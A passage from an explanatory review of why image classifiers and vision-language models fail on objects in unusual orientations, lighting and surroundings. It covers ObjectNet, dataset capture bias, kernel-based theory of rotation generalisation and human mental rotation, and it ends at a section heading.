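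Liu and colleagues state that relighting preserves the content of their pictures, and they show examples. They also had GPT-4o rate how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale. The originals averaged 3.65, the randomly relit pictures between 2.24 and 2.56, and those from the search between 2.11 and 2.17. Most of the decline therefore comes from relighting rather than from the search. These ratings do not establish whether the objects are still recognisable, because a picture can look unnatural and still clearly show a dog. Asking people to label the relit pictures would be a more direct check.

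EVA-CLIP's score of 93 per cent on the random relightings suggests that IC-Light left most of the objects recognisable, since no model should score that high if a quarter of them were ruined. The 26-point drops of OpenCLIP and OpenAI CLIP must then be mostly the models' own failures to cope with the new appearance. The argument is weaker for the searched pictures, because a search for errors will favour any settings at which IC-Light damages the object, even if they are rare. Some of the additional loss may therefore be due to the relighting program rather than the light.

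Chat models also lost accuracy on the relit photographs. Liu and colleagues asked six models from before 2025, including LLaVA-1.6 and InstructBLIP, questions about the pictures, and GPT-4 judged the answers. On average, the models answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly for the original photographs, 51 per cent after random relighting and about 38 per cent after relighting chosen by the search. The search had targeted the CLIP-type networks that such models use to process pictures, not the chat models, so a direct search might find worse cases.

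For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran two older methods that search for a harmful shadow or a patch of natural light. The shadows lowered the accuracy of the four CLIP versions by 3 to 16 points, and the patches of light lowered it by at most 3. Local lighting can reduce accuracy much further. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, tested searched patches of coloured light on the same 300 photographs. Accuracy fell from 93–98 per cent to 11–36 per cent when they added the light digitally, and they report that real light shone on real scenes also caused errors. EVA-CLIP, which had kept 84 per cent under the searched relighting, fell to 36 per cent, so a model that copes well with one kind of lighting change can still be fragile under another.

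## Which views the training photographs contain

People usually photograph a bus in its canonical pose, centered and from far enough away to fit it in the picture. A training set made of such photographs has few buses that are overturned, very close or far away, and Inception-v3 did badly on these views in 2018. The shortage of such views is therefore a natural explanation for many of its errors, although most of the evidence is indirect.

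### Photographers' habits

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, call the tendency to photograph objects in similar ways capture bias. The best-known example is that photographers almost always put the object in the centre. They also searched Google Images for "mug" and found that nearly all the mugs had their handles on the right.

To test whether collections of photographs differ recognisably, researchers trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 collections a picture came from. It was right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. When they gave it only cropped images of cars from five collections, it was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. One collection tended to show cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and another collection showed cars from less usual angles.

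Classifiers trained on one collection do worse on the others. For cars, the average score fell from 53.4 on the collection used for training to 27.5 on the rest. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them. Viewpoint is only one possible cause of the drop. Torralba and Efros also blame the choice of sources, inconsistent labels and differences between the pictures without cars. These classifiers also predate modern neural networks. The test can't reveal a bias that all the collections share. If none of them contains overturned cars, failures on overturned cars can't affect the scores.

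Mezuman and Weiss, in *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, looked for shared habits in the angles from which people photograph objects. Psychologists had earlier asked people to rate pictures of 12 kinds of object seen from different sides. For a horse, people preferred a slightly angled side view and liked the view from above least. Mezuman and Weiss downloaded pictures of the same 12 kinds of object from Google Images and sorted them by view. For 11 of them, the most common view was the one people had rated highest, or its mirror image. The exception was the horse, whose most common view had the second-best rating.

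They then used a partly automatic method to find the most common views in ImageNet for 54 everyday categories and 552 mammal categories. A person checked each result. Most categories had a preferred view, and more than 60 per cent of these views were from directly in front or from the side. The ImageNet workers had only confirmed that each picture showed the right object, so the preference came from the photographers and the search engines.

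The preferred views sometimes differ from the ones people see most often. We usually look down at dogs, for example, but many of the preferred photographs show a dog from its own height. A large set of photographs is therefore not a random sample of what people see, and a person may have seen an object from many angles that are rare in the training set.

Mezuman and Weiss's method finds the most common views but does not measure how rare the others are. A rare view can easily be missing from the training photographs. If, for example, one school bus photograph in a thousand shows the bus on its side, a set of 1,300 would contain 1.3 such photographs on average, with a 27 per cent chance (0.999¹³⁰⁰) of containing none.

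Some missing views are easy to create by editing existing photographs. Torralba and Efros suggest flipping pictures from left to right, which turns a mug with its handle on the right into one with its handle on the left, but this kind of edit can't turn a side view of a bus into a view of its underside.

### Evidence from the rendered objects

Alcorn and colleagues searched the training photographs with the correct label for the nearest neighbours of the failing poses. Most of the photographs they found looked quite different from those poses, but the researchers judged this by eye. The renderings had a plain grey background, so the photographs might have looked different for reasons other than pose. Repeating the search with renderings that Inception-v3 labelled correctly would show how close a match to expect when the pose is familiar.

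The group also searched all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, whatever their labels, for those closest to a rendering. Sometimes the closest photographs resembled the rendering and had the label that Inception-v3 had wrongly given it. In these cases, the turned object may have looked more like something else in ImageNet than like a usual view of itself. The group chose these examples because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how common such cases are.

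Alcorn and colleagues found correct answers mainly at certain angles and close to the camera, whereas confident errors were spread almost evenly over all angles and distances. This pattern also fits the idea of missing views, because a classifier that had learned only the usual views would produce it. But a classifier that had seen every view equally often would produce it too if the object's most distinctive parts were visible only from those angles.

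Ball-like objects are a useful comparison because they have no unusual orientation. Alcorn and colleagues repeated their random sampling with three footballs, a volleyball and a table tennis ball. Inception-v3 mislabelled the footballs in 4, 4 and 5 per cent of the pictures, the volleyball in 47 per cent and the table tennis ball in 48 per cent. Many of the errors on the last two were reasonable, such as calling the table tennis ball a golf ball. The median error rate for the 30 main objects was about 97 per cent.

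The classifier's reliability on footballs shows that varying an object's distance and letting the edge of the picture cut off part of it do not always cause failure. The training photographs may explain this reliability, because any photograph of a football shows an ordinary view of it, so the training set has no missing orientations. But a football also has the same round outline from every side, and its black and white pattern is easy to recognise. Alcorn and colleagues leave open whether the pattern or the variety of the training photographs makes the classifier so reliable.

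### ObjectNet

A more direct approach is to take new photographs without the usual habits. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid nearly 6,000 online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. For each photograph, a phone app asked the worker to do the following:

1. Choose an object from a short list and take it to a given room (a kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom).
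2. Turn it to match one of 50 orientations. The app showed these with an animated box whose labelled faces stood for parts of the object, such as the front and top of a chair.
3. Photograph it from above, from the side or from an angle of 45 degrees.

The app chose the room, orientation and viewpoint at random. The team removed about half of the pictures, some because workers had photographed a screen instead of a real object, which left 50,000 photographs in 313 categories. ObjectNet is only for testing, and its licence forbids training on it.

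Of the 313 categories, 113 also exist in ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5 (2018), on the dataset's photographs of these categories. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same categories. The newer classifiers were more accurate on both sets, but the gap stayed about the same.

A little extra training did not close the gap. Barbu and colleagues made an exception to their rule against training on the dataset and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet photographs per category, which raised its accuracy from 29 to 39 per cent. With 64 photographs per category, it reached 50 per cent. On 11 other datasets, eight photographs per category had typically raised accuracy by about 37 points. The team concludes that ObjectNet is difficult because of its varied views and backgrounds,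 not because of some peculiarity of its pictures that a classifier could quickly learn. However, they retrained only the last layer, and training the whole network might have helped more.

### The effect of cropping

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argues that the original ObjectNet test combined two tasks, picking out the intended object and recognizing it. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, while ObjectNet photographs tend to include other things in the room. A classifier that gives only one label may name the kettle when the correct answer is the banana next to it.

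Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and gave the classifiers only what was inside. Their accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had published for the whole photographs, and 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own tests on the whole photographs, which had given lower results. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27 to 70 per cent. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports a solid improvement from cropping to Borji's boxes.

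Clutter and small size therefore caused part of the original drop, since cropping removes the other objects and makes the labelled one larger. But Borji estimates that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if cropping added 30 points to the published results. Borji also found wrong labels and objects that people could hardly recognise, which account for some of the remaining errors.

On ImageNet itself, an object's surroundings can help. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that extending tight crops of ImageNet objects as far as possible without touching another labelled object raised accuracy by about 10 per cent. The test left out objects whose bounding boxes already overlapped, which may have made the remaining ones easier to classify. Still, the two results suggest that surroundings help when they resemble those in the training photographs and do harm when they are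 cluttered or unfamiliar.

### Why ObjectNet cannot isolate rotation

Barbu and colleagues also found that ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 points between orientations and 15 points between viewpoints. They say that using only the better settings would mostly restore the accuracy seen on ImageNet.

Their calculation exaggerates these differences. They ranked the settings from highest to lowest accuracy within each category, then averaged over the categories. Even if the room made no difference, some room would come out best in each category by luck. Each category has about 40 pictures per room, so at an accuracy of 29 per cent, luck alone would put the best of the four rooms more than 10 percentage points above the worst. Choosing the best settings after seeing the results exaggerates the differences in the same way.

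ObjectNet also can't show how much accuracy a classifier loses when a given object is turned, because its photographs generally show different objects in different homes. Its orientation labels are the app's instructions to workers, who matched them to within about 20 degrees at best. Some objects were harder to turn than others, and some workers held the object in place, covering part of it with a hand. Changing the camera's viewpoint also changes the object's pose, so the two factors overlap. ObjectPose avoids these problems by using 3D models, but its pictures are rendered.

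How unusual a rotation is also depends on the object. ObjectNet contains household items that a person can pick up and turn safely, so it has no cars or buses. Many of its objects, such as pens, spoons and safety pins, have no fixed upright position. People photograph them at many angles, so a random rotation is less unusual for a spoon than for a bus.

The original drop has since disappeared for the strongest models. The highest score so far appears to be in *Perception Encoder* (2025), which describes a vision-language model trained on 5.4 billion pictures with text and 22 million videos. The model correctly labels 88.2 per cent of ObjectNet photographs in the 113 shared categories, compared with 85.4 per cent on ImageNet. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since ImageNet has 1,000 categories, some very similar. On all 313 ObjectNet categories, the model scores 79.0 per cent.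 These results show that a model can recognise household objects in varied photographs, but they do not show whether it would recognise an overturned bus.

### Texture and surroundings

How much missing views harm a network depends on which features it has learned to use. Borji cites a 2018 study in which Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks rely more on texture (surface detail such as fur, paint or a repeated pattern), while people rely more on shape. Geirhos and colleagues also found that relying more on shape made networks more accurate and robust.

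Relying on surface detail works well when the training photographs show an object from only a few sides. Yellow panels below a row of windows may be enough to separate a school bus from everything else in ImageNet. Once a network has learned to use them, learning the three-dimensional shape of a bus would do little to reduce its training error. When the bus lies on its side, the panels and windows may be out of sight, and the remaining surface detail may fit another label better.

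Texture can't be the whole explanation, however, because in-plane rotation also lowered accuracy in the tests by Abbas and Deny, even though it keeps every visible surface in the picture. The outline, or the direction in which a pattern runs, must matter as well. In one case, a network mistook a stretcher in an unusual pose for a matchstick. The two differ greatly in size and material, but a stretcher can look long and thin from some angles, and a picture often gives few clues to an object's size. If that explains the mistake, the network did use the outline but had not learned that a stretcher can look like that.

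Surroundings can mislead a network in a similar way. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested whether current models recognise objects less well in unusual company. They measured how strongly two kinds of object, a and b, go together in the photographs of MS COCO:

score = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / (−log p(a, b))

where p(a) and p(b) are the shares of photographs that contain each object, and p(a, b) is the share that contains both. The score is 0 if they appear together as often as chance would predict, positive if they do so more often and negative if less often. For example, if a is in 10 per cent of photographs, b is in 20 per cent and both are in 8 per cent, they appear together four times as often as expected, and the score is 0.55. Toasters and microwaves have a high score, while toasters and cars have a low one.

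On real photographs, models from several families scored 5.4 to 11.0 points lower when an object appeared with unlikely objects instead of likely ones. More training data did not reliably help, since the gap was 9.5 points for a version of CLIP and 11.0 for a version of OpenCLIP trained on five times as many pictures. Photographs with unlikely combinations may also be harder for other reasons, so Gairola and colleagues generated artificial scenes as a further test. In a small comparison, DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, found 98 per cent of the target objects when they were alone but 67 per cent when they were with things that never appear with them in MS COCO. People found 98.3 and 97.3 per cent, so the objects were still easy to recognise.

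The study did not vary orientation. But unusual poses and unusual surroundings often occur together in real life, as when a bus overturns in a snowy ditch. In the photographs Zhao and colleagues collected, this combination lowered accuracy more than one would expect from their separate effects.

Gairola and colleagues could add what their training data lacked by pasting objects into photographs of places where they do not usually appear. With one such method, DINOv3 found 96 per cent of the target objects when they were among things they do not usually appear with. The improvement on real photographs was smaller, with the gap falling from 5.5 to 4.1 points. Pasting works for surroundings because the same picture of a toaster can go into any scene, but it can't supply a view of the toaster that was never photographed.

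A network might not need a picture of every side of every object, though. ImageNet shows balls from all sides and many small objects at varied angles. If a network learned from these how rotation changes the appearance of objects in general, it could recognise an overturned bus without having seen one in training. The lack of such photographs can't explain why the network fails to generalise from other objects to buses.

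## Why networks do not carry rotation over from one object to another

A network trained on spoons at many angles could in principle use what it learned to recognise an overturned bus. Several groups have tested this by training networks on some objects at every angle and on others at only a few, then showing them the missing views. Some rotations carry over to other objects, but most do so poorly or not at all.

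### What a filter does with a turned edge

A 3 × 3 filter whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1) responds to vertical edges. The network multiplies each of the filter's weights by the pixel beneath it and adds the nine results. On a patch whose rows are all (0, 0, 1), the filter gives 3, wherever in the picture the patch appears.

Turning the patch 90 degrees anticlockwise moves the bright pixels from the right-hand column to the top row, so the rows become (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The filter now gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so it no longer detects the edge.

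The network usually learns another filter for horizontal edges, because upright objects have those too. But an ordinary convolutional network does not link the two filters. A later layer that recognises a row of windows above a row of wheels has weights for that arrangement. When the bus lies on its side, different filters respond at different positions, and the network needs other weights to connect them to the label "school bus". Training on turned spoons adjusts the weights that help with turned spoons, which may not be the ones needed to recognise a turned bus. Equivariant networks avoid this by tying the filters together.

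Vision transformers have no built-in way to handle rotation either. Their first step multiplies the pixels of each patch by a fixed set of weights, much like a very large filter, and turning the picture rearranges the pixels inside every patch. The transformer also adds numbers that mark each patch's position, and the patches of a turned picture are in new positions. A transformer could still learn to treat the original and turned pictures alike.

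### A digit that is never upright

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether networks learn from examples to carry rotation over from one object to another. They took MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and rotated each image to eight angles, 45 degrees apart. They then trained networks on nine of the digits at all eight angles, and on the remaining digit, say 5, at every angle except upright.

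All three types of network did far worse on the upright 5s than on new pictures at the angles they had trained on. The three were a convolutional network, a small vision transformer and a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. The result is an average over ten versions of the experiment, each with a different digit missing its upright view. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, although networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data.

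The networks had even trained on most of the other rotations of the same handwritten 5s. But the test is harsher than it looks, because every upright digit in the training set has a label other than 5, so a network can learn to rule out 5 whenever a digit looks upright. The problem is worse for 6 and 9, because an upside-down 9 looks like an upright 6 but is labelled 9 in the training set. Some of the errors may therefore come from what the networks learned from the training data, not just from a failure to generalise. Training on photographs could have a similar effect if most of the tilted objects in them are pens and spoons.

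Using more angles raised accuracy on the missing view, and with enough of them the networks recognised it reliably. With eight angles, the nearest remaining copies of a 5 are 45 degrees from upright, but with 72 they would be 5 degrees away. Accuracy rose gradually, without the sudden jump one might expect if a network had learned the rule. Perin and Deny conclude that the networks succeed when the missing view is close enough to other views of the same digit, and support this with a mathematical theory.

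### Predicting the error from similarities

The theory relies on a known result about extremely wide networks. Suppose every hidden layer has infinitely many units, the weights start at random values of a suitable size, and gradient descent minimises the squared error. The network's average prediction then equals that of kernel regression, an older method that predicts the label of a new picture from its similarity to each training picture. The function that measures the similarity between two pictures is called the kernel. It depends on the network's architecture and does not change during training.

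Making N rotated copies of each of two handwritten digits gives 2N pictures, labelled +1 for one digit and −1 for the other. The pictures can be arranged in a circle so that the two digits alternate and the copies of each are in order of angle. The Gram matrix, K, is a table of the similarities between all pairs of pictures. If similarity depends only on how far apart two pictures are around the circle, each row of K is the row above shifted by one place.

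Multiplying K by most patterns of numbers changes their shape, but it only rescales certain patterns, by a factor called an eigenvalue. For a table of this kind, those patterns are waves around the circle. The slowest wave is constant, and the fastest alternates between +1 and −1, exactly as the labels do. The fastest wave's eigenvalue is λ_N.

Now hide the label of one picture, whose true value is +1. Kernel regression fills in the value that minimises

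yᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y is the list of all the labels, including the one to be filled in. This quantity is small when similar pictures have similar values. Write the prediction as 1 − ε, so that ε is the error, and let t be the list of true labels and e a list with 1 for the hidden picture and 0 for the others. Then y = t − εe, and the minimum is at

ε = (tᵀ K⁻¹ e) / (eᵀ K⁻¹ e)

Since t is the fastest wave, K⁻¹ simply divides it by λ_N, and the top of the fraction is 1/λ_N. The bottom is one entry on the diagonal of K⁻¹. All the diagonal entries are equal here, and each is the average of the inverse eigenvalues. This gives Perin and Deny's formula:

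ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩

The angle brackets denote the average over all 2N eigenvalues. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction. The predicted label is right if ε is below 1, because 1 − ε is then positive.

### An example with four pictures

With two copies of each digit, upright and upside down, the circle has four pictures and the first row of K is (1, a, b, a). Here a is a picture's similarity to each picture of the other digit, and b is its similarity to the other copy of the same digit.

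| Pattern | Eigenvalue | a = 0.5, b = 0.1 | a = 0.1, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 2a + b | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 2a + b | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − b | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − b | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the first case, each picture is more like the other digit than like its own turned copy. The inverse of λ_N is 10 and the average inverse is about 3.17, so their ratio, ε, is about 3.15. The prediction is 1 − 3.15 = −2.15, which gives the wrong label. In the second case, the turned copies resemble each other more. The inverse of λ_N is 0.77 and the average is 1.34, so ε is about 0.57 and the prediction is +0.43, which gives the right label.

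The label can be wrong even when a and b are equal. When both are 0.3, ε is 1.19 and the label is wrong because two of the three known pictures show the other digit. This can easily happen with real digits. Perin and Deny note that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

If b rises to 0.99 while a stays at 0.5, the error falls to 0.02. In a network with built-in rotation invariance, a picture and its turned copy have a similarity of exactly 1, so the error is zero. Training can't change a or b in an ordinary network of infinite width, because the architecture fixes them. Training it on a thousand other digits at every angle would leave the similarity between an upright and an upside-down 5 unchanged.

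More angles help for a different reason. They put more copies of the same digit close to the missing view, which makes some eigenvalues very small and the average inverse eigenvalue large. The network then labels the missing view correctly by comparing it with its near neighbours, as it would if the pictures differed in some way unrelated to rotation.

### How far the theory reaches

Perin and Deny also analysed simple convolutional networks without subsampling. If the network averages each filter's responses over the whole picture, then under its kernel a picture is equally similar to all cyclically shifted copies of itself. The error on a shift missing from training is then zero, provided the kernel distinguishes the two digits. A network with an ordinary fully connected last layer lacks this guarantee even for shifts, and neither design has it for rotation.

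In practice, the network with averaging made very small but nonzero errors on rotated digits. Perin and Deny suspect that it detects local details that a digit keeps when rotated. When they used filters that did not overlap, the network mislabelled some digits. A network without built-in rotation can therefore do well if the parts of an object still look similar after a turn.

Real digits are not evenly spaced around a circle, so Perin and Deny replaced each set of corresponding similarities with its average. They had no theoretical justification for this step, but with it the formula closely matched the exact kernel predictions for fully connected networks. The match was worse for the network with averaging. When each digit had 13 handwritten examples instead of one, the formula still predicted which cases were harder but no longer predicted the size of the error correctly. A version for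 all ten digits roughly reproduced how an ordinary trained network's accuracy rose with the number of angles.

The main limitation of Perin and Deny's theory is that it assumes a fixed kernel. In networks of realistic width, the kernel changes quickly early in training, so a network could in principle learn to treat turned copies as similar. Perin and Deny accept that other networks or datasets might show this. They have therefore proved that conventional networks lack any mechanism for learning symmetries only in the idealised case of a fixed kernel. For ordinary networks, this conclusion rests on experiments with small pictures of digits turned within the picture plane. They expect out-of-plane rotation to be no easier but did not test it, and their formal results do not cover transformers.

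### Common and rare classes

A network might still learn to ignore rotation in classes with many training pictures and carry this over to classes with few. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this on Kuzushiji-49, which has 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters. They rotated each character by a random angle and varied the class sizes from 5 to 4,828 training pictures.

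They then measured how much the classifier's probabilities change when a new picture is turned. If the probabilities are pᵢ before the turn and qᵢ after it, the change is

Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if nothing changes. If two labels go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, it is 0.37. Averaged over many pictures and turns, it was much larger for the small classes than for the large ones. The pattern held across 30 datasets in which different classes were large and small.

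Showing the small classes more often during training helped only partly, since it repeated the same few angles. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, every class had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes differed only in having more rotated copies of them. The network was still less invariant to rotation on the small classes, so those classes mainly lacked a variety of angles.

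Zhou and colleagues found a way to carry invariance from one class to another for two other changes, in background brightness and stroke thickness. They trained an image generator on all the classes together, without class labels, and used it to make altered copies of the training pictures. This raised accuracy, with each class weighted equally, from 42 to 50 per cent for the background and from 39 to 49 per cent for the strokes. Some of the improvement for the background probably came from other variation that the generator had learned, because adding the true background changes gave only 44 per cent. Even so, the training pictures contained useful information about these changes that ordinary training had not used. The team did not try rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned it.

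### New combinations of object and view

Transfer works better when the training pictures show each object from several directions and leave out only a few. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020), Madan, Henry and colleagues arranged pictures in grids, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One grid contained photographs of six types of toy vehicle from six directions. Another contained renderings of five car models from five ranges of direction, each 18 degrees wide. The researchers kept one cell in each row and column for testing and trained networks on varying numbers of the remaining cells.

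The total number of training pictures stayed the same, so networks that trained on more cells had fewer pictures from each. They did slightly worse on new pictures from those cells but much better on combinations left out of training. The team checked that this improvement was not simply due to the extra cells containing angles closer to the ones tested. Training on more combinations therefore seems to lead a network to separate what an object is from how it is turned.

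The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint. Madan and colleagues combined the two accuracies into one score by multiplying them and taking the square root, so 90 per cent on one task and 40 per cent on the other gives 60 per cent. The accuracy on each task alone did not always rise with the number of combinations.

Two separate networks, one to name the object and one to report its viewpoint, did far better on new combinations of object and viewpoint than a single network that shared its layers between the two tasks. Doubling the width of the shared network made little difference. A network that reports the viewpoint must preserve information about it. An ordinary classifier has the advantage of only naming the object, so it can discard that information.

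The views in these grids vary only mildly, however, since the cars are all upright and the directions span only a quarter of a circle. The networks also trained on each car from as many as four of the five ranges, so a missing range often had training views on both sides. This test is much easier than recognising an overturned bus after training only on upright ones.

### Which new orientations networks recognise

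*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) left much larger gaps in the training orientations and measured accuracy separately for every orientation. The researchers trained networks to tell apart 50 rendered objects of one kind, such as aeroplanes. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in all orientations during training. The rest appeared only in a narrow band of orientations. For example, they might turn fully around one axis, but at most roughly 6 degrees either way around the second and 14 degrees around the third.

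Accuracy on the missing orientations rose as more aeroplanes appeared in all orientations, even though the total number of pictures stayed at 200,000. The networks did better than chance on three kinds of missing view:

- views only a small turn away from a familiar one
- in-plane rotations of a familiar view
- views with a similar outline to a familiar one, such as an aeroplane from behind after training on it from the front

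On the remaining orientations, accuracy was at or below chance (2 per cent). The objects were still recognisable in those orientations, since the networks had no trouble with the aeroplanes they had trained on there. Accuracy below chance also suggests that the networks learned something misleading. Outside the narrow band, every training picture showed one of the fully seen aeroplanes, so an unusual orientation was good evidence against all the others. The upright 5s had the same problem.

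The researchers turned these observations into a formula. For each missing orientation, they took the smallest angle φ that separates it from a familiar one, and calculated 1 − φ/180°. For in-plane rotation, they calculated

|c · e|

where c is the direction in which the camera points and e is the axis of the turn that leads from a familiar orientation to the new one, both as arrows of length 1. The result is 1 if the object turns purely within the picture plane and 0 if the axis is at right angles to the camera's direction. They made similar calculations for the outlines, passed each number through an S-shaped curve and added the results. With the curves fitted to the data, the correlation between this sum and the measured accuracy was above 0.8. The correlation shows that the formula identifies the easier and harder orientations, but not how accurate the networks are on either.

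The gain from additional fully seen aeroplanes came mainly from in-plane rotations. This seems to contradict Perin and Deny, whose networks did badly on that kind of rotation. Part of the explanation is that the two studies judged success differently. Cooper and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold, counting networks as able to generalise to an orientation even if accuracy was just above chance, while Perin and Deny compared the missing view with views that the networks recognised well. Partial transfer can therefore count as success by the first standard and failure by the second. The objects also differ, since a turned digit can look like another digit, while a turned aeroplane still shows its wings and engines.

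Shared parts may be how the transfer happens. Cooper and colleagues examined units near the end of each network and compared their responses to an object in familiar and new orientations. If the average responses are s and g, their score is

1 − |(g − s) / (g + s)|

so responses of 0.8 and 0.6 score 0.86, while 0.8 and 0.1 score 0.22. Networks whose units scored highly for the fully seen objects also had high scores for the partly seen ones, and were more accurate on them. The researchers suggest that a unit learns to detect a feature at many angles from the fully seen objects, and then detects it on any other object that has it. This evidence is a correlation, and the team did not alter the units to see whether accuracy changed.

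The shared features can be quite general. Networks trained on aeroplanes in all orientations also got better at recognising figures built from cubes that they had seen in only some orientations, and vice versa. Results were similar for three convolutional designs and a vision transformer, and pretraining on ImageNet did not noticeably change the pattern. Training on other kinds of turned objects could therefore help a network recognise an overturned bus, but mostly when the picture is close to an in-plane rotation of a familiar view. If the bus shows its underside, these experiments give little reason to expect other objects to help. Cooper and colleagues suspect that out-of-plane rotation is difficult because it hides parts of the object.

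### From one axis to another

Little of a bent wire is hidden from view at any angle, so bent wires are useful for testing that suspicion. In *Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel (2023) generated 10,000 wire figures that resemble crumpled paperclips and trained networks to tell them apart. The training pictures showed each figure rotated only about the vertical axis, while the test pictures showed it rotated about all three axes.

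A network trained on one or two views of each figure recognised little beyond similar views. With three or more views spread around the circle, it also recognised the views in between. Even with twelve views, 30 degrees apart, it did not recognise the figures when they turned about a different axis. The same pattern appeared with untextured chairs and with other network designs. Self-occlusion can't be the only obstacle, because the networks failed on new axes even with wire figures, which hide little of themselves.

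Siddiqui and colleagues compared this behaviour with three theories of recognition. A system that reconstructed the full 3D shape should recognise the figure about any axis, but the networks did not. A system that only matched each picture to the nearest training view should do worse than the networks did on the views in between. The third theory relies on the fact that, when an object turns about a vertical axis far from the camera, the horizontal position of each point in a new view is a weighted sum of its horizontal positions in two earlier views, with the same weights for every point. A system that used this could recognise a wire figure at any angle about that axis. The networks came closest to this theory, but they failed outside the range of their training views. Even training on 21 views between −30 and 30 degrees did not help them recognise the figure at angles in the rest of the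 circle.

Networks did better at angles between the training views than at angles outside them. After training on views at −15 and 15 degrees, a network did better at 0 degrees than at 30, although both are 15 degrees from the nearest training view. The same number of pictures is therefore more useful when the views are spread around the whole circle than when they are packed into a small part of it.

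Networks also generalised better when they were trained on more figures. With training views at −60, 0 and 60 degrees, going from 10 figures to 10,000 greatly improved accuracy between 100 and 260 degrees, where there were no training views. Siddiqui and colleagues take this as a sign that the network shares knowledge between objects. The random left-right flips used in training may be a simpler explanation for why the network could generalise to this range. A wire figure turned by 180 degrees about the vertical axis looks almost like its own mirror image, so flipped copies of the three training views resemble views at 120, 180 and 240 degrees. More figures still helped, but perhaps by making the network better at recognising wires in general.

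In-plane rotation was slightly harder for these networks than tipping the figure towards or away from the camera. Cooper and colleagues found in-plane rotation easier, but their networks had trained on other objects in those orientations. In the main paperclip experiment, no figure turned within the picture plane during training, so the networks had no examples of in-plane rotation to carry over. When Siddiqui and colleagues added random in-plane rotations to the training, accuracy improved for in-plane rotation but not for tipping.

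### Pretrained models

These networks mostly started from random weights and learned a few dozen to a few thousand objects. A model with more varied pretraining may already have some of the invariance it needs. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) used artificial pictures to train networks on one set of objects and then move them to a new task. Performance on the new task depended strongly on whether the earlier training had included the kinds of change the task required. This mattered more than the number of training pictures, the architecture or the similarity between the old and new objects. Invariance can therefore carry over to new objects when the earlier training covers the right transformations.

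The internal features of large pretrained models also contain information about the direction of view. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) tested eight such models, including CLIP and DINOv2, without changing their weights. The main test scenes contained two spheres, whose centres stayed at the same pixels as the camera moved around them. Ding fitted a linear formula to calculate the camera's horizontal direction from a model's features. For seven of the models, the formula was off by 6 to 8 degrees on average, even for camera positions well outside the range used to fit it. A small neural network that used only the measured sizes, positions and shadows of the spheres was off by 63 degrees.

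This regularity would make transfer easier if every object's features changed with the view in the same way. They did across scenes with spheres, but with scanned household objects, each pair had its own pattern. The test also covers only the camera's horizontal direction and does not involve naming objects. The models' pretraining may have included similar views, so even the accurate results do not show that a model can work out how an object looks from a side it has never seen.

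## How people recognise objects in unusual orientations

People recognise most objects in unusual orientations but take longer to do so. Psychologists measured this delay decades before anyone tested image classifiers on turned objects.

### Mental rotation

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, timed people as they decided whether two drawings showed the same shape. Each shape was an arm made of ten cubes, with three right-angled bends. Half of the pairs showed the same shape in orientations up to 180 degrees apart. In the other half, one shape was a rotated mirror image of the other, so people could not answer by spotting a single distinctive part. Eight adults each judged 1,600 pairs and got 3.2 per cent wrong.

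In Shepard and Metzler's experiment, the time participants took to recognise a matching pair of objects rose linearly with the angle between them. It was about 1 second when the orientations were the same and 4 to 6 seconds, depending on the person, when they were 180 degrees apart. The participants said they imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, a process now called mental rotation. Shepard and Metzler estimated its average speed at roughly 60 degrees per second.

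Out-of-plane rotations took no longer than in-plane ones, even though they change a drawing much more. This suggests that people compare the three-dimensional shapes rather than the flat drawings. However, the experiment left out views in which one part of a shape completely hid another.

The straight line has other possible explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over whether people turn a whole mental image or compare the shapes part by part, and over whether they use images at all. Just and Carpenter tracked people's eyes during a version of the task and attributed the longer times to eye movements. The task also only requires people to compare two visible shapes, whereas to recognise a bus they have to match what they see to something in memory.

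### Naming turned objects

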